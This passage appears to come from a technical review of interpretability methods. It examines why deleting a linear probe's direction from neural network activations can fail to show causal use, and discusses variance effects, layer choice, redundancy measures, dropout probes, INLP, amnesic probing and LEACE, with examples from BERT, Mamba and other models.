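Sometimes the deletion hardly changes the activation. A routine step in fitting probes can cause this. Researchers often standardise activations first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σ so that all coordinates have the same spread. To use the probe's direction in the running network, they then have to convert its weights back by dividing each weight by σ. Coordinates that barely vary end up with very large weights.

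Suppose the activation is (y, 0.01y), where y is the label. After standardising, both coordinates equal y, and a probe with the usual penalty on large weights gives them equal weight. Converting the weights back to the original scale multiplies the second by 100, so the probe's direction is almost exactly (0.01, 1). Deleting that direction leaves about (0.9998y, −0.01y). The first coordinate shrinks by only 0.02%, so a read-out that uses it gives the same answer as before.

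Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance of the activations along the probe's direction with their variance along random directions in the same layer. In most cases, the variance along the probe's direction was tens of times larger. The exception was Mamba-130M, a pretrained model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, where the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Deleting the direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, an apparent null result, but deleting a large subspace from the same model eliminated most of its accuracy. Jiang now disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below 3.

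But high variance alone doesn't make a deletion harmful. Deleting random directions with about the same variance as the probe's lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the larger drops that Jiang found were specific to the probe's direction.

The same problem can arise without standardising. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a regression probe, which predicts a number instead of a category, places on each principal direction of the activations. These are directions chosen so that positions along them are uncorrelated. The weight is

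weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the target and the position along the direction, σ² is the variance along it, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Even a direction that has nothing to do with the target will have a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σ/√n if the target has a standard deviation of 1. With no penalty, its weight is then about 1/(σ√n). For 8,000 examples, that comes to 0.011 when σ is 1 and to 11 when σ is 0.001. With a penalty, the weight shrinks towards zero as σ does.

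Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, using 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. Earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers about birth years, so a null result would suggest a fault in the probe. They replaced one person's position along the direction with another's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match.

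The probe with no penalty predicted birth years with the lowest error. But swapping along its direction left the mean squared error between the model's answer and the other person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along a direction trained for its effect on the answer reduced the error to 6.4, so the model had a usable direction at that layer.

The unpenalised probe's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the training examples, and the probe had 4,096 weights to fit to 8,000 of them. But overfitting to a sample can't be the whole explanation, because they found the same problem in a small transformer for which the training data contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. The unpenalised probe's directions in that transformer were almost at right angles to the ones that changed the output. A low-variance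 direction can have a real but tiny covariance with the target, and an unpenalised probe inflates that too.

A well-fitted probe may also point away from the direction in which the concept changes the activation most. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes the pattern, which is the direction along which two groups of activations differ, from the filter, which is the direction that best tells them apart. Suppose the activation is (y + e, e), where y is the concept's signal and e is random noise. The groups differ only in the first number, but the best probe subtracts the second from the first because this cancels the noise. Deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, leaves (y/2 + e, y/2 + e), so the first number still contains half of its original signal.

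The gap can be much wider in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of 150 probes with the corresponding patterns. The median cosine was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At a cosine of 0.30, deleting the probe's direction leaves about 95% of the length of the difference between the groups, so a new probe would probably still work.

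### The choice of layer

Researchers often delete the direction only at the layer where the probe is most accurate. On bracket depth, every architecture that Jiang trained had two to four consecutive layers with perfect probe accuracy, so the "best" layer depended on how the software broke ties. For two of the four Mamba networks it chose the third layer, where the deletion reduced performance by 12 to 14%. For the other two it chose the fourth, where the deletion did not reduce performance. The results differed because the researcher had tested different layers, but an average over the four would have suggested that the networks themselves differed. Jiang avoids this by using the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best.

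The probe and the deletion must also use the same vector. Mamba's standard software returns each layer's output and the residual stream separately, before adding the two together. A probe fitted on that stream is therefore one layer behind a deletion made after the addition. According to Jiang, an earlier finding that pretrained Mamba had no sensitive layer came from deleting a direction from a different vector than the one the probe was fitted on.

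With these problems fixed, Jiang deleted the probe's direction at every layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned to report bracket depth. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Most accurate probe | Drop from deleting there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12th of 12 layers (98.8%) | 18.6% ± 3.9 | 8th | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
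| Pythia-410M | 23rd of 24 layers (98.8%) | 3.8% ± 4.5 | 10th | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24th of 24 layers (99.0%) | 0.7% ± 0.6 | 20th | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

Jiang concludes that probes perform best at a different layer from the one where deletion causes the largest drop in performance. The table makes this gap look somewhat larger than it is, at least for Pythia-160M, because that model's probes are already near their ceiling from the seventh layer onwards and the 12th layer is better by very little. Jiang's rule for ties puts the layer to test between the seventh and the 11th, and deletion caused the largest drop at the eighth. On parity, where the drops were small, probe performance and the drop from deletion both peaked in Pythia-160M's last layer.

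The result for Mamba is more convincing. Over its last four layers, the effect of deletion fell from 46.3% to 0.7% while probe accuracy rose to 99.0%. A researcher who tested only the layer where the probe was most accurate would have found almost no effect and missed a large one four layers earlier.

Other studies have found similar mismatches, though not always in the same order. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), patching a direction for a number's digit count changed Llama-3-8B's confidence by 0.621 at layer 5 but by only 0.018 at layer 16, although the categories were most distinct in the middle and later layers. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found the reverse when a language model had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. Probes read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but interventions had no effect there and began to work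 only near layer 36. Both studies inserted information instead of deleting it, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with Jiang's.

In a residual stream, a concept can be readable long before the first layer that uses it and stay readable after the last. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the other layers.

### An older version of the problem

Before researchers deleted probe directions from language models, they deleted single units from image classifiers. Many units responded strongly to one class of picture, and it was natural to assume that the network needed them to recognise that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with a selectivity index:

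selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In a larger network for colour photographs, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to increase the loss less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers.

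Deleting a unit can seem harmless partly because of how the damage is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units mattered a good deal for particular classes but made little difference to overall accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes in its review of this work that gains on other classes can even cancel the loss. In its own experiments, deleting selective units did more damage early in training than later, so the result also depends on when in training the units are deleted.

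Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing with ablation in four image classifiers. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their overall activity. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Probes did well both on units that responded strongly to the class and on units that responded more to everything else, but deleting the second kind had no effect. Deleting the units that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. This resembles the low-variance problem, since a weakly active unit can be informative to a probe while adding little to the sums that the next layer computes.

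Redundancy may also have hidden the importance of selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points to earlier work in which single-unit ablations suggested that selectivity didn't help, while cumulative ablations suggested that it did. Morcos and colleagues describe how training with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each step, could produce such redundancy. A network with enough capacity can still perform well if it copies information into several directions, but dropout doesn't encourage more copies than that fraction requires.

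They tested this idea on networks trained with dropout fractions between 0.1 and 0.3. Some networks were trained on true labels, and others on random labels that they could only memorise. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the share of deleted units passed the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster. We would expect this pattern if several units carried copies of the same information, although the experiment didn't identify the copies. Deleting any one of those units would then change almost nothing, even if the network depended heavily on them as a group.

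## How can redundancy be measured?

The evidence that dropout makes networks store copies was indirect, because Morcos and colleagues never located the copies. Two methods measure redundancy more directly. One compares the information in the parts of an activation with the information in the whole. The other compares the damage from removing parts one at a time with the damage from removing them together.

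### Comparing the halves with the whole

Let D be the concept's label, and split the activation Z into two parts, Z1 and Z2, such as the first and second half of its numbers. If both parts carry the same information about the label, adding up what each carries counts it twice, so

I(Z1; D) + I(Z2; D) > I(Z; D)

Suppose D is a fair coin flip and each half is a copy of it. Each half alone gives 1 bit of information about D, and both together also give 1 bit. The amounts from the two halves therefore add up to 2 bits, 1 more than the whole gives.

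The opposite case is the product code from the section on probes, also known as exclusive-or. One half holds the coin flip a, the other holds b, and the concept D is their product. Someone who knows only a can guess D only at chance, so each half carries 0 bits about D while the whole carries 1. No probe could find D in one half, and a researcher who looked only there would wrongly conclude that it was absent. Information that only the combination provides is called synergy. A synergistic code is fragile because deleting either half destroys the concept.

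Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, set out to measure redundancy and synergy separately. Their method, partial information decomposition, splits the total into redundant information R, which either part provides, unique information U1 and U2, which only one part provides, and synergy S. None of these can be negative, and they add up as follows:

I(Z1; D) = R + U1

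I(Z2; D) = R + U2

I(Z; D) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives

I(Z1; D) + I(Z2; D) − I(Z; D) = R − S

So the information test measures redundancy minus synergy. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), researchers traditionally took a positive difference to indicate redundancy and a negative one to indicate synergy, as if a system could not have both. In the table below, a, b and c are independent coin flips, and the label in the last two rows has two components.

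| Label D | Z1 | Z2 | Bits in Z1 | Bits in Z2 | Bits in Z | Halves minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c | c | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| ab | a | b | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| c and ab | a and c | b and c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a and b | a | b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, both halves hold a copy of c, and they give ab only when combined. This is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, which cancel in R − S. In the last row, each half holds its own component, so there is no redundancy or synergy and the difference is also zero. A difference of zero therefore doesn't rule out redundancy. A positive difference shows that there is redundancy, because S can't be negative, so R must be at least as large as the difference.

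### Why there is no agreed measure

The three equations have four unknowns, so someone has to define one of them. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking each value d of the label in turn and asking how much each part reduces the surprise of that value on average. They keep the smaller of the two reductions and average over the values:

R = Σ p(d) · min[I(D = d; Z1), I(D = d; Z2)]

This formula gives the right answer in the first three rows of the table but not in the last. Suppose a is whether a subject is singular or plural and b is whether the verb is in the past or the present. The label then has four equally likely values, and each half reduces the surprise of each value from 2 bits to 1. The formula therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, although one half contains only the subject's number and the other only the verb's tense. It compares how much information the halves provide,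 regardless of what that information is about. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the formula does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric alternative.

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses another definition. Among all joint distributions that preserve each part's actual relationship to the label, it finds the one in which the two parts together carry the least information about the label. Synergy is the true total minus that minimum. In the last row, the label determines both halves, so only the actual distribution qualifies, and synergy and redundancy are both 0. In the third row, this definition correctly gives 1 bit of each.

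Decomposition becomes harder with more parts. Three parts need 18 terms instead of four, and Williams and Beer put the number for eight parts at more than 5 × 10²². *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) describes finding a decomposition without negative terms as surprisingly difficult even for three parts. The older single number doesn't help either. Williams and Beer show that its usual extension to three parts equals +1 bit both for three copies of a coin flip and for a label that is the parity of three independent flips, where no two parts together reveal anything about the label.

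Work on language models therefore takes components two at a time. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy and redundancy for every pair of attention heads, averages over the pairs that each head belongs to, and ranks the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The most synergistic heads are in the middle layers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites ablations in which removing synergistic heads disproportionately harmed performance on complex tasks, whereas redundant codes degraded gracefully. We would expect this if redundant heads compensate for one another's removal. But the method measures the information that heads share as they process text, without reference to any labelled concept, so a high redundancy score doesn't identify what a head may share with other heads.

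### The test applied to BERT

In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) ran the information test on a labelled concept. Their D was the depth of each word in its sentence's parse tree, a diagram of the grammatical structure with the main word at the top. Their Z was the 768 numbers in BERT's activation for that word at the fourth layer, which they split into two halves of 384. They used 5,000 examples from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed text, and estimated the information with MINE, a method that trains a neural network to make the estimate.

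They tested the original BERT and two versions trained further, one to answer questions about a passage and the other to judge whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). The estimates are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and their standard deviations over five trials were below 0.2.

| Model | First half | Second half | Whole | Halves minus whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
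| Original BERT | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Natural language inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The redundancy can't exceed the information in the less informative half. In the original BERT, it would therefore be between 2.1 and 2.2 nats, so the second half repeats almost everything the first half contains about word depth.

These figures may overstate the redundancy, because MINE estimates a lower bound on the information. A lower bound is enough for the halves, but showing that they add up to more than the whole requires an upper bound on the whole. The full activation has twice as many inputs as each half and may be harder to fit, so its estimate could fall further below the true value.

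The label can supply the missing upper bound. No activation can carry more information about word depth than there is uncertainty about it, which is at most the logarithm of the number of possible depths. The estimates for the halves of the original BERT add up to 4.8 nats. For the whole to carry that much, the words would need more than 120 different depths, which ordinary sentences don't have. BERT therefore passes the test if the estimates for the halves really are lower bounds.

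Tucker and colleagues' estimates may be too high. An estimator can overshoot by fitting quirks of its sample, and they report no estimate on held-out text. They also don't report the label's entropy, which limits how much information it can carry. A label can carry 2.8 nats only if it is at least about as varied as one with 16 equally common values. That seems high for word depths, since most words sit fairly near the top of the tree.

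*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) reports more general faults. For estimators like MINE, the variance of a key average over n samples is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats. At 2.8 nats this bound is about 15/n, so a few thousand words are enough, but at 20 nats it is nearly 500 million divided by n. More importantly for measuring redundancy, MINE and its relatives failed a basic check when the information was high, which was that two independent pairs of images should together carry twice the information of one pair. The redundancy test relies on the same property, because the information in two halves with nothing in common should add up exactly to the information in the whole.

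Activations nearly always identify the input, which is a problem here too. If each half is enough to identify the input, both halves contain everything about the word's depth, and even a network with random weights would pass a perfect version of the test. In practice, MINE detects something closer to what a modest neural network can extract, so running the same test on an untrained BERT would show how much of the redundancy comes from training. Tucker and colleagues report no such comparison.

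### One signal spread over many units

Even with perfect estimates, a positive result doesn't necessarily mean there are separate copies. For example, 100 units might each agree with a yes-or-no label 60% of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote of any 50 would then be right about 92% of the time, and a vote of all 100 about 98%. Each half would carry at least 0.6 bits about the label, while the whole can't carry more than 1, so this activation would pass the test.

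Yet no unit is much use alone. A probe with equal weights on all the units finds their common direction, and deleting this one direction leaves almost nothing for a linear probe to read. Counting the directions that must be erased before a probe fails would therefore give a very different measure of redundancy.

The result also depends on how the researcher splits the activation. The activation (y, y) passes, with 1 bit in each number. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one lies along the diagonal, the same activation becomes (√2·y, 0), and the halves carry 1 bit and 0 bits. The activation still carries the same information, but its halves are no longer redundant. Tucker and colleagues accept that other splits are possible and claim only that their activations contain some redundancy.

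### Probes that have to use every copy

Tucker and colleagues wanted to know whether redundancy masked BERT's use of syntax. They edited an activation by gradient descent, changing its numbers step by step until a probe read a different parse, and then ran the later layers on the edited activation. If the probe reads one copy of the parse and the model uses another, the edit doesn't change the output, just as deleting the wrong number changed nothing in the toy network.

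Their remedy is to train the probe with dropout on its input, which sets a random share of the activation's numbers to zero in every batch. For example, suppose the activation is (y, y), with y equal to −1 or +1, and the probe predicts y as a weighted sum. Dropout sets each number to zero independently half the time. With weights (1, 0), the probe is exactly right when the first number survives and predicts 0 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.50. With weights (2/3, 2/3), the error falls to 0.33. The probe therefore does best by relying on both copies, and an edit made through it changes both. They switch dropout off while editing.

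They trained two kinds of probe, one for word depth and one for the distance between pairs of words in the parse tree. They tested the original BERT on sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". A plural verb fits if the girl and the dog belong together, and a singular verb fits if the dog starts a new clause. Without dropout, distance probes could push the model towards the verb that fitted the chosen parse, but depth probes had little or no effect. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the depth probes had a much larger effect.

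The question-answering model was the more important case because earlier work had found no sign that it used syntax. One of its prompts was "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" With ordinary distance probes at the second layer, changing the parse shifted the probability of the first noun phrase by at most 2 percentage points. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the shift was about 20 points. Two other sets of prompts gave smaller effects, but with depth probes, every nonzero dropout rate did better than no dropout on all three sets.

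Redundancy may not fully explain the earlier null result. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data, while the previous work stopped at 30, and even an ordinary distance probe then had a small effect. That effect shrank when they went back to 30 passes. Better probing accuracy can't explain the benefit of dropout, though, because dropout made the probes worse at parsing.

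Dropout may also help for a reason unrelated to copies. In the previous section's example (y + e, e), the best probe pointed away from the concept's main direction because it cancelled noise. Dropout discourages this because the cancellation fails whenever one of the two numbers is missing. The larger effects are good evidence that the model uses syntax and that ordinary probes had missed this, but weaker evidence that the probes had missed it by reading the wrong copy.

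Tucker and colleagues also tried to improve the question-answering model's answers by editing its fourth-layer activations towards the correct parse. They wrote 288 prompts in which only the verb determines the answer, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The edits improved the model's answers, and using dropout in the probes usually increased the gain, although the probes with the most dropout did worse when the edits went furthest. Random damage is unlikely to improve answers, so this result supports the claim that the model uses the syntactic information it encodes.

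Dropout helped modestly. On the validation prompts used to choose the layer, editing the fourth layer gave a best F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 73.4 with ordinary probes and 75.8 with dropout. The best share of exactly correct answers rose from 62.5% to 65.6%. Nearly all such shares in that comparison are multiples of 1/64, so the validation set probably had 64 prompts, and the gain would be two prompts.

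The inference model passed the information test as clearly as the original BERT, but edits never shifted its predictions by more than 1%, whatever the dropout rate. The same was true of edits to a second inference model, which had trained on extra examples meant to discourage shortcuts. Both inference models predicted that the second sentence followed from the first on every prompt in the main test. So a model may encode a concept redundantly without using it for the task.

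Tucker and colleagues then gave both models the correct parse on prompts from the collection that had supplied the extra examples, and neither improved. This result is informative for the first model, which scored 50%, but the second already scored 99% and had almost no room to improve. Giving the second model the wrong parse would have been a better test.

### Removing parts together

Joint removal measures redundancy in the network's behavior, so it doesn't require estimating information. If either of two parts is enough, removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. In the redundant toy network from the first section, removing either part alone doesn't lower accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 50 percentage points.

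If two parts of a network contribute independently, the drop in performance from removing both equals the sum of the drops from removing each alone. If they work in sequence, the joint drop is smaller than that sum. For example, suppose A passes the concept to B, and B passes it to the output. Removing A, B or both lowers performance by 50 points, so the ratio of the joint drop to the sum is 0.5. A ratio above 1 suggests redundancy, while a ratio below 1 suggests a different relationship, such as parts working in sequence.

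Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reads the ratio the other way round. The model is Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to find features in its activations, then chose eight groups of three, with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven of the groups all three features related to the same biological process, such as cell division. Kendiukhov removed the features singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured the change in features at layer 17 using Cohen's d, which divides an average change by its standard deviation. The ratio for three features is

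|d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

The ratio for a single feature is 1.0 by definition, because it is d_A divided by itself. The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases as one removes more features, partly because removing the third feature added almost nothing once the first two were gone.

Removing all three features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects in 4,703 of the 5,000 cases in which a layer-17 feature changed significantly, and a larger effect in only 7. If the features had been interchangeable copies, the first two removals would have done little and the third would have done most of the damage, so the joint effect would have exceeded the sum. The features may well carry overlapping information, but these results give almost no evidence that one can replace another.

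A chain is a likelier explanation, since the three features in each group come from successive layers. Kendiukhov found such chains in a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026). Removing a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 strongly reduced another at layer 5 (d = −3.84), and removing the layer 5 feature reduced a cell-division feature at layer 17 (d = −2.66). In that study, Kendiukhov takes such reductions as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

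The formula alone can also push the ratio below 1. It adds up the sizes of the separate effects and ignores their signs, so an increase and a decrease that cancel in the joint run still count in full in the denominator. If the effects were additive, with random signs and similar typical sizes, we would expect ratios of about 1/√2 = 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for triplets, which is close to what Kendiukhov found. The signs probably aren't that random, because about 80% of the significant effects in the companion study were reductions, but cancellation could still account for part of the shortfall. A floor effect could also contribute, since a feature that has already switched off can't fall further.

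The eighth group combined features from two different processes, DNA repair and cell division. If low ratios came from copies of the same biological information, this group should have had a higher ratio than the others. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average of 0.59 for the rest. One group is limited evidence, but this result doesn't support the claim of redundancy.

A fairer test would choose features from the same layer, so that neither could feed into the other. It would also keep the signs and look for cases where removing either feature alone has little effect but removing both has a large one. One might look for a backup attention head the same way.

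### Random subsets of a layer

Testing every combination of units in a wide layer is impossible, but one can test a random sample of combinations. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new linear probes on random subsets of units from the last layer before the output of image classifiers. In ResNet50, which has 2,048 units in that layer, a probe trained on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of pictures in ten classes.

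One measure, diffused redundancy, is 1 − f/N, where N is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that reaches, on average, a set share of the full layer's performance. With the share set at 90%, a ResNet50 layer scored 0.90 on CIFAR10, so a random tenth of its units was enough. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the same layer scored 0.20, so four fifths of its units were needed. Redundancy therefore depends on the task, and a single score for a network would hide this. Accuracy averaged over classes can also mislead, because dropping units reduced accuracy mostly in a few classes.

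The redundancy faded in versions of ResNet50 trained with a narrower last layer. When that layer had only eight units, the probe needed about 90% of them. Dropout at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8 made almost no difference, which is surprising if dropout works by encouraging networks to store copies, as Morcos and colleagues suggested.

When k was above about 20% of the layer, a random subset of k units did roughly as well as the first k principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. This suggests that each unit is a different mixture of a smaller number of shared signals, so a probe can recover those signals from any large enough subset. This is the spread-out signal described earlier in this section, not a set of separate copies. A researcher could still read the concept after discarding hundreds of random units, but lose it after deleting a few well-chosen directions.

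A new probe's success on a subset of units also doesn't show that the original network could work with only those units. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained new weights for each subset, whereas the network's output layer has fixed weights, learned with every unit present. Their measure shows how widely the information is spread across the layer. To find out how many units the network can do without, one would have to remove units and run the rest of the network unchanged.

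## What happens when everything a linear probe can read is removed?

If a concept is still readable after one deletion, a researcher can delete again. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on a set of activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation, or all of its directions if the concept has more than two values.
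3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so later deletions don't undo earlier ones, and a single projection can remove all the directions at once.

Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to keep classifiers from relying on gender, so they tested INLP on GloVe, an older set of word vectors with one fixed vector per word. A linear probe could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, which would make it highly redundant. But they had labelled the words by their positions along a single line between "she" and "he", so it is odd that the label took 35 rounds to remove.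 The number of rounds turns out to be a poor measure of redundancy.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether a running model needs the information a probe reads. They tested BERT, which is trained mainly to predict hidden words from their context. They deleted everything INLP could find about a grammatical property from the output of BERT's last layer, then measured how often the final step still predicted the right word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the results below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%.

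| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
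| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues' main finding was that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model needs a property. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that probe accuracy can mislead. Probes read them far better than the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet deleting them did no harm. The researchers suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

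The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the deletion left only 30 directions, and deleting the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion.

The evidence for coarse part of speech is much better, because removing it caused the kind of errors one would expect. With the words hidden, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb for 200 before the removal and 3,982 after it. Deleting random directions left accuracy on determiners at 84%.

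Elazar and colleagues also retrained the final step with the correct part of speech as an extra input. Accuracy on visible words rose to 97.3%, so the deletion had probably not destroyed much else BERT needed, although retraining could have made up for some of the damage.

These results date from 2020. Deleting hundreds of directions to remove one property is a crude test, and a smaller edit that removed the same property would be much easier to interpret.

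### When exactly a linear probe fails

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a much smaller edit is enough. Their theorem is about probes trained with a convex loss, which includes cross-entropy and squared error, the usual choices. For such probes, these three statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe achieves a lower loss than the best constant guess.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
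- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the concept's label.

If the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, a linear probe with a convex loss can do no better than giving every example the same output. Because the probe is linear, its average output over the examples with a given value equals its output at their average activation, which is the same for every value. Because the loss is convex, giving all the examples with that value their average output can't increase their average loss.

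The converse is easiest to see for a concept that is either present or absent. Let p be the share of examples in which it is present, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without it. Start with a probe that ignores the activation and always predicts a probability of p. The slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its weights is

slope = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is zero only if the two averages are equal. Otherwise, moving the weights slightly in the direction of μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

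Deleting one direction, μ₁ − μ₀, is therefore enough for a concept with two values, and a concept with k values requires deleting at most k − 1 directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that deleting one such direction for gender removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

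Among all the linear edits that equalise the averages, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the directions that are correlated with the label, and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this reduces to

r(x) = x − Δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·Δ), where Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here μ is the overall average of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The vector w is the direction of the best linear probe under squared error. In the earlier terms, w is the filter and Δ is the pattern, so LEACE measures the activation along the filter and subtracts along the pattern. Deleting a probe's direction uses the filter for both steps, which is why it often leaves the concept readable.

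The theorem covers a probe's loss but not its accuracy, so an edit can meet the theorem's condition and still leave information about the concept that a simple threshold can detect. Suppose the activation is a single number that is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the number is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest. The average is 0 whether or not the concept is present, so no linear probe can lower its loss by using this number. Yet the rule "present if the number is above 0.5" is right for every absent case and three quarters of the present ones, or 87.5% of the time if the two are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about the area under the ROC curve, which would be 0.75 in this example.

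### Why the number of directions is not the number of copies

A small example shows why INLP needs so many rounds. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the presence of a concept raises both by 1 on average. Both also contain independent, normally distributed noise, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The average activations with and without the concept differ by (1, 1), but the best probe gives less weight to the noisier number, so its direction is (1, 0.25).

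We can measure how far apart the two groups are along the best direction, in standard deviations of the noise. At first, this separation is

√(1²/1 + 1²/4) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12

INLP first deletes the probe's direction, leaving only the activation's position along the perpendicular direction, (−1, 4)/√17. Along this direction, the averages differ by 3/√17 ≈ 0.73 and the noise has a standard deviation of √(65/17) ≈ 1.96, so the separation is now 0.73/1.96, or about 0.37. A new probe would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 71% for the original. INLP therefore runs a second round, which deletes the only direction left.

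The table compares the possible edits. The last column gives the mean squared distance the activation moves, measured from the overall average and assuming the two groups are the same size.

| Edit | Directions deleted | Separation left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the probe's direction, (1, 0.25) | 1 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Run INLP to the end | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Delete the difference of averages, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
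| LEACE | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |

INLP can need two rounds even when only one number carries the concept. Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them points along (1, 1). The concept then affects only the first number, and the second is just noise that is correlated with the noise in the first. INLP still takes two rounds, because rotating the axes doesn't change what linear probes can do. The second round deletes the part of the signal that the first probe's direction didn't cover.

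The count can also be too low, because INLP may remove both copies in the toy activation (y, y) in a single round.

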